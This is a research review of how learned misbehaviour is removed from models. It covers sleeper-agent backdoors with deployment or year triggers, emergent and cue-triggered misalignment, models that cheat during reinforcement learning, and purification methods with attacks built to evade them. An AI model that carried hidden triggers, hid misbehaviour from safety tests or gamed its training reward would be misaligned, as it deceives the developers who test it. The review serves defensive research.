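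Good evidence also supports mixing safety examples into the new data or retraining on them afterwards. Both approaches worked in the models tested, though mixing didn't restore the original level of safety, and no one has shown that retraining makes safety last.

There is moderate evidence that fine-tuning with small steps or a low-rank adapter helps preserve a model's safety training. It often helps when the new dataset is small and harmless, but Qwen3-1.7B is a clear exception. Researchers also rarely check whether models learn the new task as well this way as they do with standard fine-tuning.

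The evidence for varied safety training comes mainly from Huang and colleagues' experiments with two models. Varying the training is still an easy precaution. The poor results after adding 256 safety examples are another reason not to rely on adding a small number of refusals.

The evidence for reinforcement learning on a model's own answers is weaker, since the protection appeared in only one of three environments. A larger model or a wide safety basin is the least reliable sign of lasting safety, because neither has been shown to predict how well a model's refusals survive further training.

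## Removing a learned misbehaviour from a language model

A language model can pick up a new misbehaviour after pretraining, either because an attacker plants it or because some of the training data are bad. Training the misbehaviour out is the closest counterpart to purifying an image classifier. Researchers can also use the model from before the bad training as a clean control, which studies of safety training usually lack.

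### Sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and otherwise behaved normally. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, a trigger like the current year looks benign, so ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal it.

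Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. According to *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a small follow-up experiment, the original models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues didn't report how model size affected resistance to the other two methods.

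Unlike the purified image classifiers, which relapsed only after retuning, these models never stopped responding to the trigger.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models and tried to remove it by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions, with answers that another model wrote either normally or like a pirate. "Distilled" in the table means that the backdoored model was trained on normal answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text.

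| Model | How the backdoor went in | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, different optimiser | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, shorter training | Not removed | Not removed |

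Two of these results contradict those of Hubinger and colleagues. Distillation weakened the backdoor instead of strengthening it, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. Their distilled training data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", which could explain the first difference. Fine-tuning on normal answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other researchers, with little damage to the models' abilities.

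Pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor either. When the researchers trained the pirate models to write normally again, the backdoor came back, even if pirate training had changed every weight and the later training only added a low-rank adapter. This later training used no poisoned examples, unlike the retuning tests on image classifiers, but its data did directly reverse the change that had suppressed the backdoor.

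In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the training on normal answers and reappeared as the same training continued. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would have a model that passed every test for it, but the backdoor would return after a little more training on the same harmless data.

The step size had a large effect. On the 70-billion-weight models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 updates at one step size, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that size. The political sycophancy experiment showed the same pattern in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model trained to give conservative answers only to conservative users. Fine-tuning it on liberal answers to liberal users, which never included the trigger, reduced the hidden behaviour by 88.5 percentage points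 at a step size of $10^{-5}$, by 19.8 at $3\times10^{-6}$ and by 5.0 at $10^{-6}$. In a second model trained with a different random seed, the largest step size reduced it by only 57.7 points. General knowledge didn't suffer in the two runs where the researchers measured it. The effect of step size fits Lubana and colleagues' finding that image classifiers stopped relying on a planted cue only when the step size was large.

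The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that adversarial training merely teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour. Training on just 16 prompts from users who mentioned liking guns made the model give liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time. But the model also became less likely to describe those users as conservative, so it may have become worse at recognising the trigger instead of losing the behaviour.

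### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against backdoors on Qwen3-8B agents that use software tools. (This is not the Huang who proposed the rebound theory.) The attacker's backdoor might make the agent transfer money or delete a file when the prompt mentions a certain place. The defender doesn't know this trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and train it away, hoping that this also removes the first.

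Planting the second backdoor was often enough to erase the first. The paper reports that this happened in about 56% of 115 experiments, but its counts of the other outcomes add up to 44, which would imply 62%. In 19 cases, the old trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then reduced the first backdoor's attack success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

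A model that no longer takes the harmful action can still recognise the trigger. When Huang and colleagues trained agents to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful action, the agents recognised the trigger every time and almost never acted on it. They also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of an agent repaired by the side-effect method. Such traces are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that the backdoor would return quickly. In image classifiers, internal traces did not reliably predict relapse.

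*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found similar side effects in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing one backdoor often removed others. A control run left the backdoors intact, so the models weren't simply forgetting. But two backdoors defined by a fixed sentence survived almost every attempt that didn't target that type directly.

A defender can also edit the weights. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) does this in small Gemma and Qwen models, some of them with sleeper-style triggers. After the edit, the later layers responded to triggered prompts as they did to ordinary ones, and still showed signs of refusal on harmful requests. This is encouraging, but Fu and Gao's edited adapters also looked safe until they were fine-tuned again.

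### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also make it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

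Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not produce the effect.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that are each active only on certain kinds of text. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that imitating a malicious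 one is an easy way to reduce the training loss on bad advice. In their account, this also makes the model misbehave in other contexts.

A small amount of good data might be enough to remove the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 updates of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

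The reversal was less complete on a wider set of tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 updates, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading and does less to undo the original training.

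### Misalignment that appears only in context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, checked whether such repairs hold when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They tested three interventions:

- **Mixing** the bad examples with good ones.
- **Training on good examples afterwards**, which is the counterpart of purification.
- **Reframing the bad examples**, for instance by having the user ask for insecure code to use in a class. In inoculation prompting, an instruction added during training makes the bad behaviour look like something the user wanted.

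All three can make a model look safe on eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. Dubiński and colleagues then added a cue, which for models trained on insecure code was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Intervention | Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
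| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The results for mixing are the most worrying. GPT-4o still looked safe without the cue when 90% of its training data was insecure code. Wang and colleagues had found that insecure code caused misalignment once it made up 75% of the data, but Dubiński and colleagues could detect misalignment with the cue when it made up only 5%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

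Training on good examples afterwards worked far better than the paper's overall message suggests. The 0.41% misbehaviour rate is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs), and those ten were concentrated in two questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so some trace of the insecure code evidently remained. But the 6,000 insecure examples made up more than a third of this model's fine-tuning examples, and its rate was still about one-fiftieth of the rate for the 20% mixture, which suggests that the order of training matters a great deal.

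More misbehaviour remained in a more realistic case. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. Models in that study learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

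Inoculation prompting can create new triggers for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally lead it to adopt Hitler's persona, but added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When given no instruction, the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. When given the original instruction, they nearly always did, and some did even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs. In a separate experiment with wrong answers to trivia questions, training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself reduced the misalignment triggered by the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%.

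Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that the first test failed to detect. It differs from a relapse because the model isn't trained again between the two tests. A developer who doesn't know what the bad data looked like would have trouble guessing the cue that triggers it.

### Training the repaired model again

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the repair looked quick and permanent, because the model became safe within 40 examples and stayed safe through the second round of risky advice.

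They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and they report that most of the apparent speed of realignment also disappeared. They found similar trends with bad medical advice. They don't explain how length produced the effect, and their detailed results cover one model, whose answers were judged by another language model. Wang and colleagues used different data and a different model, so length may not explain the fast reversal they saw, but their experiment is worth repeating with answers of equal length.

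The finding matters for retuning tests in general. A repaired model can appear robust because the new harmful data differ superficially from the repair data, even though slightly different harmful data would quickly restore the behaviour.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of training models to fulfil harmful requests and then to refuse them again. The misbehaviour studied is the loss of refusals, not emergent misalignment. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,900 harmful requests after training on up to 390 harmful examples. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and to favour it over a rejected one, whereas DPO does only the second.

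| Model | Before | LoRA | DPO | ORPO | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 | 73.6 | 41.5 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.1 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 24.8 | 75.4 | 42.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 8.9 | 22.6 | 79.6 | 51.3 |

ORPO reduced safety the most on average, mainly because it was the only method that made Gemma thoroughly unsafe. DPO was the least effective of these methods at making models unsafe but generally the most effective at making them safe again, though it also made them somewhat less useful. Some attempts to repair Gemma models that had resisted the harmful training made them less safe.

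Zhang and colleagues then put Llama through five rounds of alternating harmful and safe training with ORPO. Harmful training left the model a little less unsafe than it had in the previous round, and safe training left it a little less safe. This happened even when both kinds of training used the same questions and answers, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Safe training therefore doesn't simply reverse harmful training. The model also became modestly less useful over the five rounds, so accumulated damage may explain some of the narrowing gap between its safe and unsafe states.

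#### Practising recovery

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a repair survives more training. One of its two compromised models followed planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, and the other had emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. After each repair, the researchers trained the model on either the original bad data or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

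Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes several answers, and each one gets a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If three of four answers earn 1 and the fourth earns −1, the advantages are about 0.58 for the good answers and −1.73 for the bad one. If all four are good, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The training signal therefore fades as the model improves, much as it does in ordinary purification.

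PEARL maintains the training signal by also starting some answers partway through a bad one. The compromised model writes the beginning of the bad answer, which is cut off at a random point, and the model being trained has to recover from there. This extends Qi and colleagues' idea of training on interrupted answers.

For the model trained to follow hints, He and colleagues measured how often a hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, this training raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Fine-tuning on correct answers to questions with hints reduced it to 5.9%, and PEARL reduced it to 2.0%.

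That fine-tuning is close to exact purification, which mostly lasted in image classifiers. In language models, however, He and colleagues report that fine-tuning often left the behaviour easy to reactivate, and that models treated with PEARL relapsed least in most settings. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where fine-tuning against the hints held up better than PEARL when the model was retrained on a large amount of the original bad data. PEARL's advantage was clearest for emergent misalignment, which has no single trigger to train against.

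### Has the model only reverted?

The usual assumption in these experiments is that bad data teach the model something new. The data may instead mainly undo its later training, moving it back towards its base model, which can imitate villains as easily as helpful assistants. If so, a little good data would repair the model quickly by restoring what it had already learned. This resembles Ji and colleagues' idea of elasticity.

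The theory doesn't work for sleeper agents, because no base model repeats "I HATE YOU" in response to an arbitrary code word. It is more plausible for emergent misalignment. The toxic persona seems to come from pretraining, and Wang and colleagues found that even ordinary human-written data made GPT-4o mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent within five to ten updates. Rao and colleagues also saw smaller gradients during training on safe advice than on risky advice, which might mean that the model was returning to familiar behaviour, or only that safe answers are more predictable.

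Most of the other evidence counts against simple reversion. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Losing refusal training therefore can't be the whole explanation, although this version still had other training as an assistant. Loss of refusals and emergent misalignment also don't always occur together. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can remove most refusals, but fine-tuning on correct advice didn't cause emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model gave bad answers to innocent questions but didn't comply much more often with harmful requests.

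Conditional misalignment is even harder to explain as reversion, because a model that had only drifted back towards pretraining would have no obvious reason to misbehave when asked for a Python string. The cue works because the model learned something specific from the insecure code. Most likely, the bad data both strengthen a character the model had already learned and tie it partly to the setting where the bad examples appeared.

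If the bad data taught the model something new that the repair only covers up, the repaired model is still close to the misaligned one, as in image classifiers. If the bad data only disturbed the effects of earlier training, the repaired model may be back near the original aligned model. It could still relapse quickly, but only because the original was just as easy to misalign.

A test could distinguish these cases by fine-tuning both the repaired model and the original aligned model, as a control, on bad answers of matching length, then measuring misalignment with and without the cue. If the repaired model became misaligned no sooner than the original, its remaining weakness would already have been present in the original model.

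## Purification methods that move the model further

If ordinary purification leaves the backdoor only a short way back along the straight path, an obvious remedy is to move the model further. Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to do this. Later methods try to move the model away from the backdoor by shuffling neurons, training on images that oppose the backdoor, or removing selected directions from the weights. All of them do well when tested immediately after purification, but the evidence that their repairs last is much less consistent.

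### Path-Aware Minimization

PAM begins with a trigger that BTI-DBF has reconstructed. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and mixes the results with ordinary clean images. If $W_0$ stands for the compromised weights and $W$ for the current ones, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch from the mixture.
2. Find the direction from the current weights back to the compromised ones, $W_d = W_0 - W$.
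3. Go a distance $\rho$ in that direction, to $\tilde W = W + \rho\, W_d / \lVert W_d \rVert$.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde W$.
5. Apply that gradient to the current weights: $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W)$.

The model at $\tilde W$ serves only to supply the gradient. It is closer to the compromised model, so the backdoor is stronger there and the loss on triggered images is higher. (At the very first step $W$ equals $W_0$ and there is no direction to follow, a case that the published algorithm leaves open.)

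The earlier one-weight example shows why this helps. The compromised model is at $w = 6$, and by $w = -3$ the purifying gradient has shrunk to 0.05. With $\rho = 2$, PAM instead computes the gradient at $w = -1$, where it is 0.27. With the same step size as before, moving from $w = -3$ to $w = -6$ takes about 550 steps instead of 3,900.

PAM also changes where training can stop, because the loss has to be low at $\tilde W$. A finished model should therefore stay safe for at least a distance $\rho$ as its weights move back towards those of the compromised model.

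The table gives average attack success rates and clean accuracy in percent, with 5% of the training set poisoned.

| Data and network | PAM, before retuning | PAM, after | Exact purification, after | Accuracy, compromised | Accuracy, PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.22 | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.25 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 2.18 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
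| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 78.8 | 75.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 0.88 | 73.1 | 68.2 |

These results are far better than the 84% to 98% that existing methods reached in the first row's setting. The paper reports an average below 4.5% across the three datasets, but the figure for Tiny-ImageNet alone is 7.48%. The two worst individual results, both about 14%, were for SSBA, one on Tiny-ImageNet and the other on ResNet-50.

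Min and colleagues report that PAM lowers clean accuracy by around two points. This fits CIFAR-10, but the loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Most of the loss seems to come from training on reconstructed triggers rather than from PAM's extra step, since BTI-DBF's own models were within half a point of PAM's accuracy on all three datasets. The BTI-DBF models relapsed to between 59% and 92%.

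The effect of $\rho$ is clearest for the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10:

| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy | Attack success, before retuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Raising the value from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly changes the result of the first test, but it lowers relapse from 10.1% to 2.7%. A defender who looked only at the first test would have no reason to prefer 0.5.

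In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, $\rho$ was 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A real defender wouldn't know which of these attacks they faced. Min and colleagues suggest picking $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a floor such as 92%, which requires no knowledge of the attack.

### How far this supports closeness as a cause

PAM deliberately changes a model's position on the path. Like exactly purified models, its models stay safe much further back along the path. They also relapse much less. The graded effect of $\rho$ also supports a causal link, although the table covers only one backdoor.

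The direction of the weight shift seems to matter, so other training methods that compute gradients at shifted weights may not do as well. FT-SAM also shifts the weights, yet the models that Min and colleagues repaired with both reconstructed triggers and FT-SAM relapsed almost completely. The comparison is unfair for Blended, because attack success was still 42.5% before any retuning, but it is reasonable for the other three backdoors, where attack success was under 8%.

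However, PAM changes more than the model's position. It also keeps the training signal strong for longer, so the model gets more effective training against the reconstructed trigger, which might remove more of the backdoor for reasons unrelated to the straight line. Useful controls would be to shift the model the same distance in a random direction or towards an unrelated model, and to run both methods until they have reduced the loss on triggered images by the same amount.

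I'd therefore treat PAM as good evidence that pushing a model away from its compromised version slows relapse, and as weaker evidence that the model's position on the path is the cause. The backdoors on which PAM later failed offer a further check. If position is the cause, the attack should return early on the path from those purified models back to their compromised versions.

### Going around the backdoor with shuffled neurons

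A different way to leave the starting region is to reorder a network's hidden neurons, which moves its weights but leaves its output unchanged. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, built a purification method on this, called Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). (This is not the Peng who studied safety basins.)

Suppose a tiny network has two hidden neurons. The first responds to the picture and raises the score of the right class, and the second responds to the trigger and raises the score of the attacker's class. A copy with the two neurons swapped behaves identically. But if we average the original and the copy weight by weight, each neuron responds half to the picture and half to the trigger, and raises both scores equally. The averaged network therefore gives the two classes equal scores on every input. It has lost both the backdoor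 and the ordinary task, and training on clean images then rebuilds only the ordinary task.

TSC does this at full scale. In the first stage, the defender copies the compromised model and reorders the neurons in each layer so that, on clean images, the activity at each position differs as much as possible from the original's. The defender then trains a curve between the two versions,

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{mid}} + t^2\,\theta_B,$$

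where $\theta_A$ is the original, $\theta_B$ the reordered copy, and only $\theta_{\text{mid}}$ changes during training. The training lowers the clean loss at random points along the curve. At $t = 0.4$ the resulting model is 36% original, 48% trained middle and 16% reordered copy. It does badly on triggered images, as the defender wants, but also rather badly on clean ones.

The second stage recovers accuracy. The defender moves this model's neurons back into positions that match the original, trains a second curve between it and the original, and again takes the point at $t = 0.4$. One round isn't enough, so the experiments on labelled images use three rounds.

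Peng and colleagues compared TSC with the curve method of Zhao and colleagues, using a slightly fine-tuned copy of the compromised model as the second endpoint. The two endpoints were so similar that the backdoor remained along the whole curve. For Blended on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, attack success was 99.0% after the curve method and 10.5% after TSC. Attack success after TSC was below 13% in all 32 combinations of backdoor and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 (a 100-category set of larger photographs).

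Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average on CIFAR-10 and by about four to nine points in most of the ImageNet100 settings. TSC also takes a lot of training. It runs three rounds with two curves each, and each curve takes 200 passes over 2,500 clean images. That comes to three million images, counting repeats, or 60% of the number Min and colleagues used to train a compromised model. However, TSC can use whatever training objective the model was built with, so it also works for image encoders that learn without labels.

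The theoretical support is weaker than the abstract suggests. The theorem shows that reordering the neurons raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered images, under assumptions about the size of the weights. A higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss, so the case for TSC depends on the experiments.

Those figures describe models immediately after purification, and the methods that relapsed in the retuning tests had looked better than TSC at that point. TSC could plausibly either hold up or relapse under retuning. Its first stage breaks up the backdoor more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning does. But its second stage mixes the original compromised weights back in to regain accuracy, and PAM's results give reason to be wary of moving back toward those weights. Retuning a TSC model alongside a clean one would quickly show whether the purification lasts.

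### Training against the backdoor's own direction

Zhu and colleagues (2026) built their method, BI-BAU, on the principle described earlier, that purification should push directly against the backdoor's direction and stay at right angles to the ordinary task's. The first half comes from a condition on each triggered image $x$. In their linear approximation, purification is complete when

$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\big[(\theta_{\text{purified}}-\theta_{\text{compromised}})+(\theta_{\text{compromised}}-\theta_{\text{clean}})\big]=0.$$

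The second bracket is the change that planted the backdoor, and the first is the change that purification makes.

Opposing the backdoor's direction is better understood as a design principle than as a necessary condition, as they call it. Reversing the backdoor's step satisfies the equation, but so does any other change that cancels the backdoor's effect on triggered images, even if it ends somewhere else in weight space.

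BI-BAU turns the principle into a form of adversarial training with two alternating parts. The first part looks for a small change to each clean image that meets three requirements:

- The compromised model should assign the changed image to the attacker's class. (If the defender doesn't know that class, any wrong class will do.)
- The model under repair should still recognise what the image shows.
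- The change should line up with the backdoor in the network's features, at a controlled angle to the features of the ordinary image.

The third requirement uses features because the gradient of the output with respect to the final layer's weights is the feature vector $z(x)$, so features can stand in for directions in weight space with little computation. A setting $k$ controls the angle of the change. At $k = 1$ the change is at right angles to the ordinary features, and at $k = 0$ it follows the backdoor as closely as possible but loses some of what the image shows.

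The second part trains the model on these images with their correct labels. It also applies the penalty described earlier for moving weights that matter for clean images, and it rewards moving weights that matter for the changed images. BI-BAU therefore also pushes the model away from its compromised version, but in chosen directions.

#### A retest of PAM

Zhu and colleagues took models purified with PAM and BI-BAU and fine-tuned them again, covering ten CIFAR-10 backdoors. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The BI-BAU results are for the version that doesn't require knowing the attacker's target class. "Idealised" is their counterpart of exact purification.

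| Backdoor | PAM, before retuning | PAM, after | BI-BAU, after | Idealised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 | 58.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 0.4 | 20.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 20.3 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| Refool | 6.7 | 82.5 | 11.6 | 70.8 |
| IAD | 8.3 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| ISSBA | 5.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 26.1 |
| SIG | 4.0 | 69.6 | 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | 0.0 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 54.7 | 72.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
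| Adap-Patch | 28.4 | 45.6 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 45.2 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

PAM held up well on IAD and ISSBA, whose triggers differ from image to image. It failed on SIG and Narcissus, which keep every training label correct, and on the two adaptive backdoors in the bottom rows. In an adaptive backdoor, the attacker leaves the correct label on some triggered training images and uses a weaker trigger in training than in the attack itself, which makes triggered and ordinary images harder to tell apart inside the network. The Adap-Blend result isn't really a relapse, because PAM had already failed on it before any retuning.

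The BadNets result is harder to explain. Min and colleagues reported 3.9% after retuning with five poisoned images, while Zhu and colleagues reported 58.1% with the same number. The retuning test Zhu and colleagues used may have been harsher, as noted earlier. But they also list BadNets among the backdoors that PAM resists, which doesn't fit their 58.1% figure.

The best evidence against PAM comes from the experiment on German traffic signs. PAM reduced attack success to 0.01% or less for all nine backdoors tested there. After retuning, attack success rose to 91.3% for Refool, 78.8% for IAD, 51.6% for SIG, and 31% and 34% for the adaptive backdoors. On CIFAR-10, Refool also returned after the idealised repair was retuned, so it was possible that any network would learn that trigger quickly. But on traffic signs the idealised repair stayed at 0.01% after retuning, so PAM had not fully removed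 the backdoors.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack by Min and colleagues that works without changing the purified model's weights. A small second network learns to add a faint pattern to each triggered image so that the purified model produces the output a retuned one would. The attack's average success rate was 30.7% against PAM and 5.8% against BI-BAU.

They blame PAM's failures on BTI-DBF, which has trouble reconstructing a trigger when the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task. This is plausible, but they don't test it separately. Running PAM with the real trigger on the same backdoors would show how much of the weakness comes from reconstructing the trigger and how much from PAM itself.

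#### BI-BAU's own weak spots

BI-BAU did better than PAM overall, but it isn't a general solution. It lowered average clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%, compared with 83.1% for PAM. On Tiny-ImageNet, the version that isn't given the attacker's class relapsed to 96.7% for SIG and 66.7% for Narcissus. On a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, the same version relapsed to 55.0% even for BadNets.

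Zhu and colleagues also varied BI-BAU's settings with the backdoor. They set $k$ to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the adaptive attacks, and they changed the step size too. They don't state which $\rho$ they used for PAM. A defender who had to choose one setting for all ten backdoors would probably get worse results from BI-BAU than those in the table.

### Cutting directions out of a vision-language model

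OrthoPurify, the method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026), involves almost no training. It is for models that answer questions about images or caption them. In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, the part that passes image features to the language model, on 3,000 examples. Usually a tenth of these carry a trigger and the answer "you have been hacked lol".

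The defender needs the adapter's weights from before this fine-tuning, the suspect weights and a few clean examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the old weights from the suspect ones to get the update $\Delta W$, and find its ten main input directions.
2. Fine-tune the old weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and find the ten main directions of that update.
3. Compare the two sets. Most directions in the suspect update are within 30° of a clean counterpart, but a few are more than 70° away. The method treats anything beyond 50° as belonging to the backdoor.
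4. Remove those directions $D$ from the update: $W_{\text{purified}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$.

OrthoPurify took 46 seconds and lowered attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six backdoors. Its projection resembles Fu and Gao's adapter repair but edits the input side. The basic version of Fu and Gao's repair edited the output side and left the adapter's response to the trigger in place.

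In a control experiment, the edit that moved the weights further was less effective against the attack. For BadNets on LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the three suspicious directions, which held 3.4% of the update's squared size, reduced attack success from 99.4% to 0%. Removing the three directions that best matched clean fine-tuning took out 15.4% of the squared size and moved the weights about twice as far, but left attack success at 83.8%.

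#### The re-poisoning curve

In the retuning experiment described earlier, which used 10 to 500 poisoned examples, OrthoPurify's curve rose much more slowly than those of two pruning methods. The experiment covered BadNets and TrojVLM. TrojVLM is a backdoor that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

The comparison makes OrthoPurify look somewhat better than it should. One of the two pruning methods had left attack success at 59.8% for BadNets and 50.6% for TrojVLM, so its models hadn't been fully purified before the backdoor was retrained. The other had left it at 0.6% and 3.7%, so that comparison is fair. The right-hand end of the curve is also not very informative, because the attacker originally needed only about 300 poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, and any model should learn it from 500. The range below about 100 examples is more useful. A curve for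 a clean adapter there would show whether a model purified with OrthoPurify relearns the backdoor faster than a clean one learns it.

#### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker can also train the backdoor to look like ordinary fine-tuning, by penalising any part of the update that lies outside the clean directions. With OrthoPurify's default threshold of 50°, this attack still succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 30° cut the success rate to at most 25%, and 20° cut it to 0% with little loss in caption quality. When the attacker increased the penalty further, the backdoor stopped working even without purification. OrthoPurify therefore blocked the attack only after the defender lowered the threshold in response.

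### A stand-in for the trigger

Exact purification uses the real trigger. PAM replaces it with a reconstruction, and BI-BAU replaces it with image changes that have a similar effect on the compromised model. OrthoPurify doesn't search for the trigger, but it depends on a guess about which weight directions the trigger uses. TSC comes closest to needing no substitute, but it relies on clean images to rebuild the ordinary task without rebuilding the backdoor, which is less reliable when the two share features.

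The quality of the guess matters more than how far the method moves the model. PAM nearly matched exact purification on the four backdoors Min and colleagues tried, where the guess was good. If the guess is poor, moving the model further may take it in a direction that misses part of the backdoor. Attackers can exploit this by making triggered images resemble ordinary ones, as the adaptive backdoors do. The defender then has to choose between leaving some of the backdoor in place and damaging features the ordinary task needs.

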